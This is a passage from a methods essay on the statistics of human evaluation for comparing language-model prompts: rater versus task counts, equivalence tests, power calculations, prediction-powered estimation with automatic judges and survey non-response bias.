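Asking five people about each of 20 tasks gives 100 judgments, but they provide less information than 100 independent ones would. If prompt B happens to produce an unusually good list for the barking dog task, all five raters will see that list.

Suppose B's win rate varies from task to task with a standard deviation s. With N tasks and K different raters for each, and an average win rate near 50%,

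variance of the observed win rate = (s² + (0.25 − s²)/K) / N

More raters shrink only the second term in the brackets, while more tasks shrink everything. With s = 0.2, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Raters per task | Judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.112 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 0.050 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.050 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.025 |

Twenty raters on each of 20 tasks give no more precision than one rater on each of 100 tasks, although they provide four times as many judgments. Even an unlimited number of raters could not bring the standard error for 20 tasks below 0.045. A win rate of 60% would then be about two standard errors from 50%, so the study would have a roughly even chance of detecting it.

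Theory supports collecting one judgment on each of many items when the goal is to find out which system is better. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) considers two classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, and a fixed budget for human labels that are sometimes wrong. Researchers often collect several labels for each item and take the majority. Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label for each of many items gives a better chance of identifying the better classifier. Labeling a new item adds more information about the comparison than making an existing item more reliable with a second label.

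*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite result. It looked for the smallest number of ratings that allows a reliable comparison when raters genuinely disagree. For every data set it tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the design that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. The best split between items and raters per item depended on the measure. Measures that respond to the whole spread of answers, not just the most common one, gained most from additional raters.

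The two results apply to different questions. Dorner and Hardt assume that each item has one correct label, which raters sometimes miss. Pandita and colleagues treat disagreement as part of what a model should reproduce, and measuring disagreement about an item requires more than one rater. A researcher who wants to know which of two prompts gives more varied lists is closer to the first case and should favour more tasks over more raters per list. One who wants to know whether people disagree about particular lists, or whether a score matches the average verdict on each list, needs several raters per list.

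A comparison with many tasks still needs many raters. If the same three people judge all 400 tasks, the result may reflect their shared taste. This is probably one reason Card and colleagues recommend more raters per item, since every rater in their simulations judged every item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) tested the effect of treating raters as individuals with consistent habits. When the simulation followed each rater across items, the best number of raters per item for one data set and measure rose from 40 to 100, and significant results required a larger total budget.

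When the margin is small, even a very slight correlation between judgments matters. Lee calculates that a margin of 0.05 needs 1,051 independent judgments. If the correlation between any two judgments were just 0.001, for example because they all concerned one task, no number of judgments would give as much precision as 1,051 independent ones.

Sessions are a third thing to vary, and the cheapest, because generating new lists costs almost nothing compared with paying a rater. Homan, Korn and colleagues note in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that estimates of a model's reliability usually rest on at most a few responses per input. A verdict on one list from each prompt depends partly on which lists the model happened to produce, so if a second rater judges the same task, it is better to show them new lists from new sessions.

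### Finding no difference does not show equality

If prompt B beats prompt A on 11 of 20 tasks, the 95% interval for B's true win rate runs from about 32% to 77%. The result is far from significant, but it does not show that the prompts perform equally well, because B could be much better or much worse than A.

Showing that two prompts are equally good takes about as many judgments as showing that they differ. If win rates between 45% and 55% count as practically equal and the true win rate is exactly 50%, an equivalence test needs about 1,080 judgments to have a 90% chance of success. With 20 judgments, the test cannot succeed, because the 90% confidence interval is always too wide to fit within that range.

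The same caution applies to a search that finds nothing. Suppose a researcher checks 30 lists from separate sessions and finds no duplicates. If 10% of all lists contained a duplicate, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9³⁰, or 4%, so a rate just below 10% is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level. Dividing 3 by the number of checks gives a quick estimate of this upper limit, here 3/30 = 10%. To rule out a rate of 1%, the researcher would need about 300 lists without a duplicate. Thirty pairs from a single list would not count as 30 checks, because they are not independent.

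### A gap of two percentage points

*Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a realistic example of a gap too small to confirm. The researchers collected 307 moral dilemmas, each with two opposing options, and added two alternatives to each. One was a compromise that kept part of what both sides wanted. The other reframed the problem, for instance by bringing in someone the original options had ignored. People wrote the alternatives for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote them for the other 143.

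Five people then chose among the four options for each dilemma. The majority chose one of the two alternatives in 99 of 164 dilemmas (60.4%) when humans wrote the alternatives, and in 89 of 143 (62.2%) when GPT-5 wrote them. Choi and colleagues describe the two rates as similar.

We can work out how many judgments it would take to confirm this gap of 1.9 percentage points. The two rates come from separate groups of dilemmas, so both contribute random error, and the number needed on each side is

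n = (1.96 + z)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. This gives about 10,600 independent judgments per side for 80% power and 14,200 for 90%. The study had 164 dilemmas on one side and 143 on the other. Asking 70 people about each dilemma instead of five would give about 10,000 responses per side, but they would still concern the same 307 dilemmas.

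The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 points in favour of the human-written alternatives to 13 points in favour of GPT-5's. The study therefore shows neither that people prefer GPT-5's alternatives nor that they like both equally. Few readers would care about a gap of two points, so it would be more sensible to test whether the gap is smaller than, say, ten points. This would take about 510 dilemmas per side for 90% power. The existing data fall just short of showing that the gap is that small, since the 90% interval extends to 11 points in favour of GPT-5.

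The same dilemmas were enough to detect a much larger gap in models' choices. Fifteen language models faced the same choices as people, and on average they picked the alternatives 41.0% of the time when people had written them and 82.0% when GPT-5 had. Choi and colleagues point out that the human-written and GPT-5-written alternatives belong to different dilemmas, which could account for part of this gap. But people judged both sets of dilemmas and showed almost no gap, so a difference between the dilemmas would have to affect models far more than people to explain the models' gap.

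A separate, direct comparison also produced clear results with far fewer dilemmas. In it, 61 people compared alternatives that human writers, GPT-5 and two other models had written for the same 100 dilemmas. Human-written compromises won 29% of their comparisons and human-written reframings won 24%, while GPT-5's won 58% and 68%. By the formula for preference tests, distinguishing a 29% win rate from 50% takes only about 60 independent judgments. The two tests measured different things, since people chose what someone should do in one and the better-written proposal in the other.

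## Getting more from a limited number of human judgments

Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 263 human judgments, but many studies can collect only 100. Some ways to get more information from those 100 require only planning, while others require thousands of automatic scores or a large recruitment campaign.

### Using the same tasks for both prompts

As with diversity scores, the easiest improvement is to compare both prompts on the same tasks. If the two prompts' ratings vary equally and their correlation across tasks is c, using the same tasks multiplies the variance of the difference between their average ratings by 1 − c. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the number of ratings needed.

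Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured the saving from rating every system on the same texts, using six collections of human ratings of machine translation. Using different texts for each system would have increased the variance of a comparison by an average of 16% in one collection and 181% in another, where a study would need 2.8 times as many ratings for the same precision. Sharing texts reduced the variance for at least 98% of the system pairs in every collection.

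A vote between two lists already has this advantage because both lists answer the same request. When people rate each list separately, the same raters should see lists from both prompts, in random order, so that a generous rater raises both averages equally.

### Choosing tasks that separate the prompts

Some tasks can't reveal a difference between the prompts. If there are only four sensible ways to stop a tap from dripping, both prompts will probably produce all four, and every vote on that task is close to a coin toss. Dropping such tasks increases the average margin.

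A researcher can find them without human judgments by generating several lists per prompt and comparing their embedding scores. The selection should depend on the size of the difference, not on which prompt scores higher. People should then judge new lists.

Selecting tasks, by this or any other method, makes the result less general. Lee advises using broad, varied tasks for claims about everyday use, and selected tasks for ranking versions of a system on a small budget. An honest report of the result would say: "Prompt B won 70% of votes on the 25 of 100 tasks where the embedding scores differed most." Rating some of the other 75 tasks and weighting the two groups by size would support a claim about all 100 tasks, but the margin would again be small and require a large sample.

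### Asking about pairs of options

Raters can also compare two options at a time, which takes far less reading than comparing whole lists. They don't need to check every pair, because a random sample of pairs is enough to estimate how often two options are the same under a written rule.

If the two options in each pair come from separate sessions on the same task, one divided by the share of matching pairs is the order-2 effective number of options. A model whose options match 10% of the time is as varied as one that draws from ten equally common options, and a match rate of 5% corresponds to twenty.

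Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% with 90% power takes about 580 pairs per prompt. At 20 seconds per pair, rating the pairs for both prompts takes about six and a half hours, compared with nine hours for 263 votes on whole lists. Each option should appear in only one pair so that the pairs are independent.

The method assumes that raters apply the rule consistently, and it measures repetition rather than how varied a list seems to its reader. But it scales well to many prompts because each prompt gets its own score. Comparing five prompts head-to-head takes ten comparisons, while scoring them separately takes only five samples of pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also points out this advantage of separate scores.

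### Stopping early under a fixed rule

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the false positive rate. With five equally spaced checks, two equally good prompts will show a statistically significant difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

A stopping rule written down in advance avoids this. One simple version checks the results once, halfway through, and uses a p-value threshold of 0.029 both then and at the end, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. To detect a 60% win rate with 90% power, the researcher plans for 290 votes and checks after 145. If the true win rate is 60%, the study has a 59% chance of ending at the halfway check, so it takes about 204 votes on average, compared with 263 for a study without that check. If the prompts are equally good, the study will almost always need all 290.

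Studies that stop early overestimate the difference somewhat. In this example, they report an average win rate of about 63%. The calculation assumes independent votes, so it doesn't hold if the first 145 votes cover only a few tasks.

### Prediction-powered estimation

An automatic judge can score thousands of lists, but its scores may be biased. *Prediction-powered estimation* uses a random sample of human ratings to correct them. To compare two prompts:

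1. Generate a list from each prompt for 2,100 tasks, and have the judge score every list.
2. Choose 100 of the tasks at random, and have people rate both lists for each.
3. On the other 2,000 tasks, calculate the judge's average difference between the prompts.
4. On the 100 rated tasks, subtract the judge's difference from the people's difference and average the results. This is the judge's mean error.
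5. Add the mean error to the average from step 3.

Suppose the judge puts prompt B ahead by 0.50 points on the 2,000 tasks. On the 100 tasks that people also rated, the judge puts it ahead by 0.60 and people put it ahead by 0.25. The mean error is 0.25 − 0.60 = −0.35, so the estimate is 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15.

The result is lower than the people's average of 0.25 because the 100 tasks seem to have favoured prompt B by chance. The judge gave prompt B a bigger lead on those tasks than on the other 2,000, and the method adjusts for that difference.

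A weak judge's scores are a poor guide to such luck, so the full formula gives them a weight, λ:

estimate = λ × judge (unrated tasks) + people (rated tasks) − λ × judge (rated tasks)

Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. Because the rated tasks are a random sample, the two judge terms cancel out on average, so the estimate is unbiased for any λ chosen in advance, however bad the judge is. The best λ, which researchers usually estimate from the rated tasks, depends on how closely the judge's differences follow people's.

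With the best weight and a very large number of unrated tasks, the human ratings become worth 1/(1 − r²) times as many, where r is the correlation between the judge and people:

| Correlation r | Human ratings saved (r²) | 100 human ratings do the work of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 104 |
| 0.41 | 17% | 120 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 156 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 278 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 526 |

The number of unrated tasks matters too. If r is 0.8 but there are only 100 unrated tasks, the 100 ratings give an estimate as precise as 147 ratings alone would.

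### How good are real judges?

The 0.41 in the table comes from *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell and colleagues, 2025). Three people and a model judge, Claude Sonnet 4, rated 20 pairs of stories. The correlation between the human and model ratings was 0.41 overall, ranging from 0.22 for the development of the story to 0.42 for its plot. Pham and colleagues consider this enough to confirm the direction of the judge's rankings. A correlation of 0.41 would only slightly reduce the number of human ratings needed, and with 20 pairs the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.72, so 100 human ratings combined with the judge's might be as precise as anything from 100 to about 210 human ratings alone.

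For a comparison of two prompts, the relevant correlation is between the difference in the judge's scores for the two prompts on each task and the same difference in people's scores. A judge that can't tell the prompts apart on any one task doesn't reduce the number of human judgments needed, even if it correlates well with people across tasks because it correctly rates shop names as more varied than advice about dogs.

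Noise in the human ratings also limits the gain. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reused 228 expert ratings of 98 research ideas from the study by Si and colleagues. It compared random halves of each idea's ratings and estimated the reliability of the average ratings at 0.415, with an interval from 0.113 to 0.605. If 0.415 is right, even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every idea would correlate with these average ratings at only √0.415 = 0.64. With that judge's scores, 100 average ratings could give at most the precision of about 170 without them.

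### When the judge favours one side

A judge that favours one condition is misleading when used alone, and scoring more tasks doesn't remove the bias. If the judge adds 0.35 points to prompt B's lists because they are longer, scoring 100,000 tasks gives a very precise estimate of B's average score that is 0.35 points too high. Pham and colleagues tried GPT-4.1 as a judge and found that it favoured texts by GPT-5, another OpenAI model, and gave some of them near-perfect scores that their quality did not justify.

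Prediction-powered estimation removes this kind of bias, because the extra 0.35 points appear in both judge terms and cancel. This works only if people rate lists from both prompts and the rated tasks are a random sample. If people rate only the easy tasks, the correction will be wrong for the hard ones.

Gao and colleagues tested the method by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 translated texts with human ratings and 800 with only automatic scores. With a model judge called GEMBA, the intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The prediction-powered intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

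They also propose choosing an automatic metric by how many human ratings it saves. Their measure, the *Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio*, is the squared correlation between the difference in human ratings and the difference in metric scores for two systems, averaged over pairs of systems. A ratio of 0.4 means about 40% fewer human ratings for the same precision. MetricX, a metric developed for translation, narrowed the intervals much more than the word-overlap score BLEU. Metrics ranked quite differently on this ratio than on the usual measures of agreement, so the metric that best reproduces people's ranking of systems may not save the most ratings.

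The main danger is having too few human ratings. In simulations, the standard test then gave too many false positives, because it had to estimate the correlation from those few ratings. A permutation test was more reliable but less powerful. All the real data came from translation, and nobody has published saving ratios for judges of diversity.

### Spreading the ratings over the judge's scores

A simpler method uses the same automatic scores to decide which items people rate. The researcher sorts the tasks by the difference between the judge's scores for the two lists, divides them into bins, and picks tasks at random from each bin in proportion to its size. This prevents the human sample from containing too many tasks that favour one prompt.

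Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared sampling from bins with linear correction on existing human judgments, with people rating a quarter of the items. In the three collections of preference votes, sampling without bins gave a mean squared error 7 to 62% higher than sampling from ten bins. After binning, even the best possible linear correction would have reduced the error by only another 1 to 5% across all the data. Both methods use the same information, so combining them adds little. Sampling from bins is the better starting point because it requires no estimate of λ.

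The bins must not be too small. In one collection, 100 ratings covered 40 bins, and 30 of those bins got only two ratings each. Using half as many bins gave a lower error.

*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes collecting more human ratings where the judge predicts them poorly. This makes sense if earlier human ratings show where that happens, but a judge's own confidence can be a bad guide. When Liu and colleagues allocated ratings by confidence for 19 question-answering systems, the change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the judge rated the answers in its top bin as almost certain to be well supported, so that bin received five human ratings instead of 25, but people accepted only 77% of its answers.

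### Asking thousands of experts

Recruiting many more raters is the solution that takes the most expert time. The study by Si and colleagues, already large for its field, involved 104 researchers, according to the survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026). Bao, Wu and colleagues recruited far more for *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026). They collected 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 models propose hypotheses from each paper's background and central question. They then invited 112,101 authors to rate five hypotheses about their own paper for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue them. Of these authors, 6,749 took part, and 5,259 provided the final 25,139 sets of ratings. At an average of 15 minutes per person, the final ratings took about 1,300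 hours.

Models without a reasoning step produced the most similar hypotheses. Reasoning models differed more from one another and covered a wider range, but Bao and colleagues could not reliably tell whether that range was wider or narrower than the scientists'. Every model proposed the absence of an effect less often than people did.

The findings on similarity come from embeddings, so the thousands of raters do not make them stronger. The scientists' ratings can't show how repetitive the models were, because each scientist saw five hypotheses selected to be as different as possible. The comparison covers only 26 models, all from 2025 or earlier.

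The ratings do provide a large test of automatic judges. Bao and colleagues tried three models as judges, and none gave ratings that had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any quality. At 0.35, prediction-powered estimation would make an estimate from 100 human ratings as precise as one from 114 without it. When asked to compare two hypotheses directly, the best judge identified the more novel one 61% of the time, but rewording the question changed its answers.

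This agreement is weak partly because people disagree with each other. Across 26,731 conference submissions, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61% of the time. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings was more accurate than the existing judges, scoring 69% on novelty in biology and 64% in social science. Researchers can therefore use a large set of ratings to train a better judge for later, smaller studies.

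### What a large sample cannot fix

Of the invited scientists, 6% took part in the survey and fewer than 5% contributed usable ratings. Bao and colleagues found no differences between respondents and others in age, publications, citations or earlier use of AI in research. The respondents' subfields closely matched those of the full collection, and weighting the answers to represent everyone invited barely changed the results.

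These checks cover only recorded traits. Nobody knows what the other 94% think of AI-generated ideas, and that opinion could easily affect whether someone answers and how they rate the ideas.

Even a slight tendency of this kind can matter more than sample size. Suppose half of all scientists would pursue a typical AI idea, and 6% of that half respond to the survey, compared with 4% of the others. If 112,101 scientists were invited, about 5,600 would respond, and 60% of them would favour the idea. The 95% interval would run from about 59% to 61%, which excludes the true figure of 50%. With a random sample of 100 scientists who all answered, the interval would extend about ten points either way, but it would usually include the true figure.

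A low response rate is less of a problem for comparisons within each person's answers. A scientist who likes AI may rate all five hypotheses generously, but this does not affect which one they rate highest. A low response rate can still bias a comparison if the people who respond have different preferences from those who don't, for example if AI enthusiasts are more likely to respond and like bold ideas more than other scientists do.

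### Reporting a study that stays small

A small study is still useful if readers can see what it could detect. If prompt B wins 58 of 100 votes, the report should give the 95% interval, 48% to 68%, and state that the study had at least 80% power only for true win rates of 64% or more. A researcher can calculate that limit before collecting votes, because it depends on the number of votes and not on the result.

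Pham and colleagues report intervals for their 20 pairs of stories. On a seven-point scale, the stories from their new method scored 0.65 points higher for language (interval 0.13 to 1.16) and 0.20 points higher for plot (interval −0.20 to 0.61). The plot result is compatible with no improvement and with one almost as large as the estimate for language.

Releasing the data lets others combine small studies. One study with 60 votes has 80% power only for win rates of 68% or more, but five such studies combined could detect a win rate of 58% with the same power. The studies would have to use the same question and compare the same two prompts, preferably on different tasks.

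Pooling ratings across studies can be harder when the raters differ. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of models on executive decisions, warns that another group of evaluators would produce different numbers, and that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts become unavailable. If every study includes the same plain prompt as a baseline, researchers can pool the differences from that baseline, which removes any general difference in how strict the groups are.

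The release should include every option with its task, session and position, the exact prompts and model version, and the automatic scores for lists that nobody rated. It should also include every individual rating, not just the averages, with an anonymous code for the rater. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* could estimate the reliability of Si and colleagues' ratings only because the separate ratings for each idea were available. Researchers should also release studies without a significant result, because a pool of only the significant ones would exaggerate the difference.
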